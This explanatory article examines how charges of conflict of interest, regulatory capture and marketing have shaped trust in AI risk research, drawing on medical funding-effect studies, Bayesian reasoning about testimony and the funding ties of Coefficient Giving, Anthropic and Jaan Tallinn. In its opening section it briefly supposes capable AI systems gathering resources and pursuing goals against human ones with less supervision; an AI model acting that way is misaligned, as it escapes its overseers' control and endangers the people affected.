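# How accusations of financial interest have shaped the credibility of AI risk research

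## What is being disputed when a researcher's funding is questioned?

AI risk research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, and how to prevent it. Some researchers are paid by companies that sell AI, and others rely on grants from donors who share their worries. Critics have argued that this money explains the warnings better than the evidence does. The researchers and their allies reply that some of the people who dismiss the danger also have a stake in AI. Very few outsiders can check whether the danger is real, so much of the argument has been about whom to believe.

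### The field and its roots

In outline, AI risk researchers worry that as AI systems get more capable, they will carry out longer chains of action towards their goals with less supervision, and that those goals may conflict with human ones. This is partly because resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system has a reason to gather them. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) traces this argument through a decade of writing and also discusses the more familiar danger that people will use AI for bioterrorism or cyberattacks. The worst outcomes are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

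AI risk researchers test whether a model will give instructions for making dangerous chemicals, study the computations inside it, look for ways to supervise systems whose knowledge exceeds their supervisors', and draft proposals for regulation. Teams inside frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) do some of this work, as do nonprofits, university departments and government bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute.

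Outsiders mostly know the field as "AI safety", but people disagree about what the name covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want it to cover every harm from AI, including bias and invasions of privacy, and they find that people in the field tend to reserve it for catastrophes from future systems. A neighbouring field, AI ethics, formed around the harms that AI already does. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both to the mid-2010s. Relations between them have often been bad. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) list the complaints, including conflicts of interest, but argue that the two camps are partly a caricature and share a lot of ground (both, for example, doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously). The dispute over the name matters in practice because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out,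 a field's boundaries affect whom the public treats as an expert and whom politicians ask for advice.

The field also has roots in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and effort. Its donors paid for much of the early research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who described a close-knit community that relied heavily on trust and reputation and had outsized influence on policy. Effective altruist donors do not necessarily profit when warnings about AI spread, but a researcher who hopes for another grant still has a financial interest.

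### The 2023 extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, who shared that award with them and led AI research at Meta, did not sign.

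Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and few people at the leading companies had signed it. The new statement called for nothing so specific. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message, and that the aim was to unite experts who disagreed about the details. The statement did unite them, but it was a single sentence with no argument, so readers could judge it only by who had signed it.

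The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had called the Center's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign might be related to AI executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper asked the Center who funded it and got no immediate reply. It also quoted its own columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for an executive like Altman. Two weeks before the statement came out, Altman had asked the Senate for regulation and supported a licence requirement for makers of the largest models. Roose thought it an "unusual position" for company heads to argue that their own product posed grave risks, while other people thought it looked like a strategy.

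### Conflict of interest

People who question a researcher's funding may be alleging any of several faults, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same. The mildest charge is that the researcher has a conflict of interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine in 2009, defines this as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the profession, which in research is getting the answer right. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they do harm only when they outweigh the primary interest.

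The committee held that a conflict of interest exists whether or not anything goes wrong. To say that someone has one is "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". A researcher who owns shares in Anthropic and has to assess whether the company's newest model is safe to release has a conflict of interest before starting work, and still has one if the assessment turns out to be flawless.

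Unlike a conflict of interest, bias is a slant in the judgement itself, which people can have without a financial stake and can avoid despite a large one. Fraud requires deliberate deception, such as inventing data, and insincerity means saying what one does not believe. Altman could believe the extinction statement and still have a conflict of interest, so his sincerity would not answer the charge. Research cited by the committee also suggests that an interest can influence sincere people without their noticing. Likewise, showing that OpenAI stood to gain from the statement does not show that Altman was lying.

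The committee rejected the natural objection that critics should judge a professional's arguments and ignore their finances. Most people affected by a professional's decision cannot judge it, and the few who can may not be able to until the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, so it matters a good deal whether others can trust the person who made them. These reasons also apply to AI risk, probably with more force, because nobody can run a trial to test claims about extinction. Conflict-of-interest policies are based on people's circumstances because nobody can reliably inspect their motives.

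Conflict-of-interest policies focus mostly on money because it is easy to count and regulate. The committee did not think money was necessarily more corrupting than ambition. A researcher whose reputation rests on having predicted catastrophe, or on having called such predictions hype, also has a secondary interest in defending that position.

### Regulatory capture

Other accusers allege regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that could be shown to be mistaken, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Evidence that the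 industry gained is not enough, because firms can gain from a good rule too. Carpenter and Moss think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too readily. They write that if neighbours heard a father and son quarrelling bitterly a few days before the father's murder, the police might reasonably take an interest in the son, but nobody could convict him on that evidence.

In George Stigler's classic 1971 version of the theory, established firms welcome burdensome rules because the rules keep newcomers out. This is what most commentators mean when they accuse AI companies of capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy at that point, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had. Unlike Stigler,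 the majority were worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Wei and colleagues add that companies make accusations of capture themselves, in ways that seem to serve their own interests.

Capture also requires harm to the public, so anyone who uses the charge against AI risk warnings needs a view of the risk that doesn't depend on the charge. Suppose a licence requirement shuts out OpenAI's smaller competitors. If the largest models could cause a catastrophe, and licences made one less likely, the public may be better off with the rule, however much OpenAI gains from it. If the danger is imaginary, the same rule looks like a plain case of capture. There is also a middle case, in which the rule does some good but lobbying has skewed it in the industry's favour. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture and suspect that it is fairly common.

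### Boundary-work

*Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, by the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), offered a way to study this sort of dispute. Philosophers had long failed to agree on what property separates science from everything else. People still drew the line in practice, as when schools taught chemistry but not alchemy, and Gieryn proposed studying how they did so. He defined boundary-work as attributing selected characteristics to science (to its people, methods, values or organisation) "for purposes of constructing a social boundary" between science and some other activity.

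The characteristics people attribute to science change with the rival they compare it to. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted more public support for science, described it to audiences as useful when comparing it with religion and as a noble end in itself when comparing it with engineering. He used money as one way to distinguish the scientist from the mechanic, writing, "The one wants to gain knowledge, while the other wishes to make money".

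Gieryn found three uses for boundary-work. Tyndall's was expansion, a bid for authority over ground that clergymen and engineers already held. Scientists also use it to protect their autonomy, as a National Academy of Sciences panel did in 1982, when it argued that Soviet gains from American technology came mainly from espionage and equipment sales, and that the government should therefore leave university research alone. And they use it for expulsion, to push a rival out of the field with a label such as "pseudo" or "amateur". (Gieryn's own word for this in 1983 was monopolization.)

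His example of expulsion comes from Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century. Phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull, and until at least 1820 the public regarded the best known of them, including George Combe, as real scientists. The city's anatomists and their allies attacked both Combe's motives and his theory. They said his religious and political ambitions had spoiled his ability to weigh evidence. Combe held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women, but the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite. Combe replied that the experts could not judge fairly, since most of them had already declared their contempt for phrenology. He lost the dispute, and Edinburgh University denied him its chair of logic, while the British Association for the Advancement of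 Science would not let him form a phrenological section.

An accusation about money can work in the same way as the remarks about Combe's religion. A critic doesn't have to dispute the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Calling it marketing or lobbying is enough, because people judge advertisements and scientific findings by different rules, and they discount advertisements. Merchant's line about doomsaying encourages readers to see the claim this way, though it is a fairly scrupulous example, since Merchant granted that the size of the danger was up for debate.

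On 30 May 2023, two headlines described the same list of signatories differently, and both descriptions were accurate. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) used "Top AI Scientists Warn" in its headline, while Roose's article in the New York Times used "Industry Leaders Warn".

The people who issue the warnings also sort speakers in ways that affect their credibility. The page that hosts the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* labels each signatory as one of the "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". It lists Altman as a notable figure but Hassabis and Amodei, who also run AI companies, as scientists. That is a defensible description of their training, but it puts two chief executives under the heading readers are most likely to trust. The Center calls itself a nonprofit, which means it has no shareholders but doesn't reveal who funds it.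 Hinton claimed independence by leaving his job at Google the month the statement appeared, saying that he wanted to speak more freely about the dangers. Even Wei and colleagues chose not to approach anyone then working for a company that builds general-purpose models, a sensible precaution that also determined whose expertise on industry influence would count. Calling a speaker "independent" raises their credibility before anyone has examined the argument, much as calling a warning "marketing" lowers it.

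None of this has to be dishonest. Gieryn wrote that no one could accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the Academy panel of bad faith, because science is both pure and applied, and scientists compete for authority and resources while they look for the truth.

Boundary-work is a contest over authority, though, and identifying one does not settle who is right. Gieryn declined to say whether the Academy panel's advice was good for national security, and left that to the public and its legislators. Phrenology was false because of how brains are built, not because of Combe's religious mission. Combe liked to compare himself to Galileo, whom the experts of the day had also rejected, but that shared rejection was not evidence for phrenology. Calling an accusation about money boundary-work does not refute it either. A funder's interest can be a real reason for doubt, as it has proved to be in drug research,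 even when the person who points it out is also competing for authority.

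## When is a financial interest a reason to doubt a claim?

A financial interest is sometimes a reason to doubt a claim. It has no bearing on whether the claim is true, but it can lead people to say what benefits them financially. Ignoring financial interests altogether, or doubting every claim made by someone who has one, leads to mistakes that matter for AI risk.

### Motive and truth

Logicians call it the genetic fallacy to judge a claim solely by where it came from. When the complaint is about the speaker's interests, they call it a circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies show that their pollution is within the law. People may reject the studies as self-serving even though the studies may be sound. In the 1940s C. S. Lewis coined the word Bulverism for the related habit of assuming an opponent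 is wrong and going straight to an explanation of how they came to be wrong. Someone who says only that AI companies talk about extinction to impress investors hasn't said anything about whether AI could cause extinction.

Scientists' education can't show us what happens after they take a job, such as which results their employer lets them publish. Scientists who work in industry sometimes cite their education in their defense anyway. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, quote Brain, Stavely and Ortego, who argued that distrusting researchers in industry is "completely irrational" because they have the same education as researchers in government and universities and often come from the same laboratories.

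The bigger problem with answering "never" is that readers often have only the speaker to judge by, as with the 2023 extinction statement. Anyone persuaded by its signatures accepted an appeal to authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an error to side with some authorities on their word alone when others disagree, and LeCun disagreed with Hinton and Bengio. When a claim's only support is who makes it, facts about those people, including what they stand to gain, bear on whether to believe it.

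People who say that a financial interest is always a reason to doubt a claim are usually calling for something milder than ignoring it. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) write that we should be sceptical of people who assess a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it. They then report a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, three-quarters of whom said that their jobs mostly involved AI. Those researchers also have a stake in AI, so being sceptical of them should not mean ignoring them.

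People with a financial stake in a subject are often the ones who know the most about it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies are often uniquely placed to detect the harm their products do. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice that asbestos damaged lungs, because their own employees fell ill, and they kept it secret. If one of them had announced the danger, it would have been foolish to ignore the warning because the company had money in asbestos.

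### Arguments and testimony

Whether a financial interest is a reason to doubt a claim depends largely on whether the reader can check the claim without trusting the person who makes it. A reader who can follow the premises and steps of an argument doesn't need to know who paid the author. But when a claim rests on testimony, the reader is expected to accept it because the speaker is in a position to know.

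The claim that a capable AI system would have reason to gather resources, because resources help with almost any goal, is an argument, and its quality doesn't depend on whether an Anthropic employee or one of the company's critics makes it. An experiment on a freely available model, with published code, is nearly as independent of its source, since other people can run it again. A company's report on how its unreleased model behaved in a private test is mostly testimony. So is a researcher's estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, unless the researcher shows where the number came from and readers can assess each step.

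A financial interest can be a reason to doubt even a philosophical argument that readers can examine for themselves. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay by a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, responds to an open letter in which more than 150 philosophers asked journals to make authors disclose ties to AI companies. The essay's author concedes that a sound argument stays sound when Anthropic has paid for it. But a philosopher with a grant may answer weak objections at length and strong ones in a sentence or two, or draw a bolder conclusion than the premises allow, and a reader who doesn't already know the subject won't notice what is missing. Scientific papers are harder still to check, because a reader can't tell from an article whether the researchers dropped awkward data points or thought up the hypothesis after seeing the results.

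A financial interest is mainly a reason to doubt the parts of an argument that readers can't check for themselves. In AI risk research, readers often can't check much, because frontier AI companies control access to the models being studied.

### How much an interest should count

A hypothetical example shows how a financial interest changes the value of testimony. Suppose a company has built 100 models, and 20 of them are dangerous. Without other information, any one model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose someone who has examined one of the models warns that it is dangerous.

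Suppose a neutral expert warns with probability 0.8 if the model is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe. A party that gains from warnings gives them more often, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and a party that loses by warning gives them less often, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.05.

| Who warns | Warnings about the 20 dangerous models | Warnings about the 80 safe models | Chance that a model is dangerous, given a warning |
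|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral expert | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| A party that gains by warning | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| A party that loses by warning | 8 | 4 | 67% |

The last column is each party's correct warnings divided by all its warnings, so for the party that gains it is 18 out of 66. This is Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The result depends on how many times more often the speaker warns when the danger is real than when it isn't. That ratio is 4 for the neutral expert, 1.5 for the party that gains, and 8 for the party that loses.

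Even a warning from the party that gains is informative, since it raises the probability of danger from 20% to 27%. Its warnings would be worthless only if it issued them equally often for safe and dangerous models. The party that loses fails to warn about 12 of the 20 dangerous models, but the warnings it does give deserve more belief than the neutral expert's. This is the reasoning behind giving extra weight to a statement against interest, a claim that harms the interests of the person who makes it. American courts use a version of this reasoning. They generally exclude second-hand statements but admit some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they thought them true.

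Reassurance, however, is weaker evidence when it comes from a party that would lose by giving a warning. If a neutral expert examines a model and gives no warning, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to about 6%. If the party that would lose gives no warning, the chance falls only to about 14%, because that party would probably have kept quiet even if the model were dangerous.

These figures are all illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI, but they help show what people disagree about when they argue over the companies' motives. Sam Altman's warnings would read the same whichever row of the table he belongs in. Critics who call the warnings marketing or a bid for regulation put AI executives in the row of those who gain. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* suggests that maybe AI companies fund research on existential risk because it makes their technology look powerful.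 Defenders put the executives in the row of those who lose, since a company that calls its own product dangerous invites regulation and may frighten customers. The defenders' view gets some support from the long record of companies hiding harm, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect technology companies to repeat. A reader who thinks the two descriptions equally likely should end up at 33%.

One company may also belong in different rows for different claims. Saying that AI may one day be powerful enough to end civilisation could be decent advertising, but saying that the company's current model helps people make weapons probably isn't.

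The number of people who issue a warning also matters, but only if they judge independently. One neutral expert's warning would raise the probability from 20% to 50%, and a second neutral expert who reached the same conclusion independently would raise it to 80%. If the second expert merely repeated the first, the probability would stay at 50%. A list of 350 signatories could therefore provide as little evidence as one opinion or as much as a great many, depending on how they came to agree.

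### The funding effect

Replacing the invented numbers with real ones requires observing how interested parties behave. Medicine has the best data, partly because so many trials address similar questions and include funding disclosures. Researchers have compared sponsored trials with the rest and documented a funding effect, a statistical tendency for studies to favour their funders' interests.

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that each compared trials sponsored by drug or medical device makers with trials that had other sponsors. Together those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times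 as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in every 100 independent trials found a drug effective, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 in every 100 sponsored trials did.

That is a real difference, though much smaller than one would expect if sponsors simply bought their results. The reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on whether sponsored trials understated side effects, and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the data could not settle the question. They also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83), which suggests that some of the slant enters when authors write up their findings. All five reviewers disclosed that they had written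 some of the earlier reviews and some of the studies included in this one, so their own reputations were also at stake.

Tobacco research produced a far larger gap. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews of the evidence on passive smoking published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what the study was for. Thirty-nine reviews (37%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of them. When Barnes and Bero controlled for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, only the author's affiliation predicted a verdict of "not harmful". The odds of that verdict were about 88 times as high for authors with tobacco ties, with a confidence interval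 from 16 to 477. The wide interval makes the figure of 88 imprecise, but even the lower bound is a very large difference.

Readers of those reviews could not always have spotted the tie. In *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, Law (1993) reviewed a book by P. N. Lee, who had argued for years that passive smoking posed no hazard. Law complained that the book did not disclose Lee's consultancy to the tobacco industry. Law also noted that everybody accepted that the absolute risk was small, with the lung cancer risk equivalent to smoking about a fifth of a cigarette a day. When an effect is small, a reviewer can more easily conclude that it does not exist.

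The two bodies of evidence may differ partly because a trial follows a protocol and counts outcomes, whereas a review's author decides which studies to believe and how to weigh them. Much writing on AI risk is more like the reviews. It combines scattered experiments, analogies and forecasts into an overall judgement, and the author has wide discretion at each step.

### How money gets into the results

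*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Bias doesn't explain the whole gap in these raw figures, because companies don't pick drugs for expensive trials at random, and one that backs its most promising drugs should often get favourable results.

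To separate the effect of funding from differences between drugs, the economist Tamar Oostrom compared antidepressant and antipsychotic trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders (*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, 2024). Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials against its rival Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. Other funders paid for three such trials, and Effexor did better in one. Across the whole dataset, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved than when the same drug faced the same competitors without the manufacturer. Oostrom also found an innocent explanation for part of the raw gap between trials with and without the manufacturer's involvement, which is that companies test more effective drugs, though they also choose weaker drugs to compare them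 with.

Money can influence results without anybody faking data, by affecting what researchers ask and what they compare. Coca-Cola has paid for research on the link between sitting still and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Both links are real, but studying them draws attention away from sugar and cigarettes. The choice of statistical test can also influence results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how Meta's researchers accepted results that had up to a 10% probability of arising by chance if there were no effect, when they were measuring benefits to users' well-being. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 American election, which Meta's researchers ran with outside academics, used a stricter test that corrected for the number of comparisons. One result, a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump among people who had left the platform, passed the usual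 5% threshold before the correction and failed it afterwards. Each choice is defensible alone, and the stricter one is good practice, but it is a problem that the test was stricter when the finding would have been unwelcome.

Selective publication is an even simpler source of bias. A manufacturer might run ten honest trials comparing its drug with an equally good one and find that, by luck, each drug comes out ahead in five. If it publishes its five wins and one of its losses, doctors will read that its drug won five trials out of six. Oostrom found that trials were more likely to be published when the manufacturer's drug had done well, and that adding unpublished trials to the data explained most of the sponsorship effect.

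A company can mislead policymakers without running its own trials. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) simulates communities of scientists to compare a propagandist who produces biased research with one who only shares convenient results from independent scientists. Sharing independent results is in some important respects more misleading, particularly when the scientific community is large and the problem is hard, because many honest studies will then support the wrong conclusion by chance.

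### Funding the people who already agree

None of this shows whether money changes researchers' minds. Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials* reports a study in which more than half of the lead investigators of drug trials had financial ties to the industry, and those ties were associated with positive results even after accounting for who had funded the trial. The money may have influenced the investigators, or companies may have sought out investigators who were already optimistic. Stelfox and colleagues couldn't establish whether the money or the opinion came first in an earlier study, described by the Canadian university teachers' association, CAUT. In that study, even researchers with ties to a rival manufacturer were less critical of a drug than researchers with no ties, which would be odd if researchers were simply favoring their own sponsors.

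Holman and Bruner show that it may not matter whether a researcher's views or the funding came first. They examine a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Because irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, suppressing them seemed likely to save lives. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, who proposed this in 1979, warned that the drugs might also kill, and the Harvard group tested them by counting deaths, which took years. Other researchers, notably Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, counted irregular heartbeats instead, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Manufacturers funded both men. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views were the same before and after he was funded, and with steady funding he became one of the most influential people in the field.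 Counting irregular heartbeats became the normal method, even among researchers with no industry money. In 1989, a large trial counted deaths and found that the drugs increased them. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

To test whether selection alone could do this, Holman and Bruner built a simulation with 20 researchers, none of whom can be swayed by funding. The researchers choose between a drug that works 45% of the time and no drug, which works 50% of the time. In each round they run trials of whichever option they currently think is better, then use Bayes's rule to update their beliefs on their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. Some use methods that make the drug look better than it is, and others use methods that make it look worse. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies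 an existing researcher's methods. The most productive researchers are the most likely to be copied, as they would be if they trained more students.

A company then enters and funds extra trials only for researchers whose methods already make the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin. Those researchers produce more results, which sways their colleagues, and their methods become more common in the next generation. Even modest funding made the group considerably less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. A public agency that rewarded the most productive researchers made the problem worse, because the company's money had made the researchers it funded more productive. The agency helped only when it ignored company-funded work in deciding whom to support.

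A simulation can show that this process is possible, but not how common it is. The process also requires that researchers already disagree about method, because otherwise the company has no convenient researchers to choose. (Too much disagreement led the simulated group astray even without a company.) AI risk research easily meets that condition, because researchers have no agreed way to measure the chance of a catastrophe. A donor who funded only people already worried about extinction could tilt the field this way, and so could a company that funded only people who weren't.

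A researcher who says "I believed this before anyone paid me" may be telling the truth, and that is a decent answer to the charge of having sold out, but it doesn't answer the charge that the field as a whole is lopsided. If funders choose researchers who already hold a view, each researcher's opinion may be as good evidence as it was before the grant. The number of researchers who share that opinion is weaker evidence, because the funders helped to determine it.

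### Good studies and slanted literatures

Defenders of sponsored research object that it is often technically excellent, and evidence from drug trials gives them some support. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how well they randomised patients, kept track of them or reported planned outcomes. Sponsored trials more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment, a practice called blinding.

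Oostrom found that the same drugs did better against the same competitors when their manufacturer was involved. This suggests that better products don't fully explain why sponsored trials, whose methods are at least as good as those of other trials, report more favourable results. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that there was a bias that the standard checks did not detect. Those checks examine one trial at a time, so they can't reveal that a company chose a weak comparator for commercial reasons or left other trials with worse results unpublished. Similarly, careful methods in a paper from a frontier AI company are a good reason to believe its results, but readers can't tell from them whether the company withheld other findings.

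The medical evidence has limits when applied to AI. It consists mainly of correlations, and the size of the effect varies widely between tobacco reviews and drug trials, so nobody can use it to calculate how much to doubt a paper from OpenAI. The comparison groups were not free of interests either. Oostrom studied commercial incentives because they can be tied to a particular drug, which is harder to do with the ambitions of academics or governments. Evidence that companies slant research is therefore only indirect evidence about charitable donors who hope to prevent a catastrophe. Disclosure is also patchier in computing. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in only three of more than 10,000 conference papers.

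The sponsors' interests also differ. Everybody knew that tobacco companies wanted reviews to find passive smoking harmless, so Barnes and Bero could sort the reviews by whether they reached that conclusion. A company that sells AI while warning that AI could kill everyone has interests on both sides, and researchers can't measure a funding effect in the work it pays for until they work out which conclusion it prefers.

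## Who pays for AI risk research, and how close are the payers to the AI companies?

A few very rich donors have paid for much of the AI risk research done outside companies and governments. Three of them, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried (through his company), also invested in Anthropic in its early years. Anthropic's founders and employees are about to become large donors too. Most of these ties are public, but some of the figures quoted about them are poorly supported.

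### Foundations and private donors

The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a way to distribute money from Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna launched in 2011. Moskovitz is still its biggest funder. Since changing its name, it has also asked people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join shared funds for causes such as AI safety and global health. This history comes from *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article by the AI news site Transformer, which discloses in the article that Coefficient is its main funder.

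Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruist groups, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. AI safety accounts for a small part of that, about $336 million since 2017 according to the essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. This figure is best treated as rough, because the essay later gives the same number as Coefficient's total for all causes. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* cites Open Philanthropy's own progress report for a single-year figure.

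| Funder | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | about $336 million | since 2017 | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety research only | about $50 million | 2024 | Longterm Wiki |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and runs funds | $198 million | not given | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by Tallinn | $150 million | since 2019 | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
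| FTX's charitable arm | about $32 million a year | until November 2022 | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
| US National Science Foundation programme, in partnership with Open Philanthropy | $10.9 million | not given | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |

These rows can't be added up to give a total for the field because they cover different periods. Some dollars may also appear twice, since several of these bodies pass on other people's money. The essay also gives an estimate of Coefficient's share of all AI safety funding, but not the method for counting the total, so the estimate isn't much use. In October 2025 Coefficient conceded that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

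Researchers notice this concentration when they apply for money. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety organisation, wrote in May 2026 that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". The founder was a disappointed applicant, as Coefficient had turned down their request for $1 million, but the claim fits Coefficient's own admission.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Open Philanthropy had given it about $25 million in total. Redwood's tax filing doesn't identify the donors who stopped giving. The drop probably looks worse than it was, because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. Redwood used its savings to keep operating and spent $2.9 million in 2024. Still, an organisation whose income can fall to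 almost nothing from one year to the next has a strong reason to stay on good terms with its donors.

In 2022 the field had a second source of large grants, the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange collapsed that November, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Some nonprofits never got the promised grants they had counted on, and others faced demands to return money already received. The collapse left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

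### Companies and governments

Frontier AI companies pay for risk research mainly through the salaries, shares and computing power they provide to their own staff. This spending is hard to estimate, partly because the same work often serves two purposes. Research on making a model follow instructions, for example, can reduce risk and improve the product.

The companies could easily outspend the donors, though. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). That is about $90 million a day, more than Open Philanthropy committed to technical AI safety research in all of 2024. Spending 1% of that revenue on risk research would come to $163 million in six months.

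Company researchers also have the most direct financial interest of anyone in the field. Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and leads its research on interpretability (working out what computations happen inside a model), has about 243 million shares and options in the company, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the $83 price of Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, they come to about $20 billion, a far larger interest than any foundation grant creates.

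Governments pay for some of the rest. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. A government institute's budget doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price, but governments have other interests, such as attracting AI companies. Public money is also sometimes tied to the private donors, as in the American programme in the table, which was a formal partnership with Open Philanthropy.

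### The early investors

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, had been funding work on AI safety for years before Anthropic existed. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026) reports that Dario Amodei approached Tallinn in early 2021 while looking for investors in the new company. Tallinn then led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* lists Tallinn as an observer on Anthropic's board.

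Tallinn seems to have kept a large stake, since the title attributes a billionaire's fortune to it, but that doesn't establish which person, company or foundation legally owns the shares today. Whoever owns them, Tallinn has not become quieter about the danger. On 6 December 2026 Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reported that Tallinn had told the BBC to expect "extinction in the next few years" if AI did not stay under human control. Tallinn wanted a halt to the training of new models, though existing ones could stay in use. A halt would probably hurt a company that lives by selling better models each year, so this looks like a statement against interest. (A determined critic could answer that it would also freeze the market while Anthropic was near the top.)

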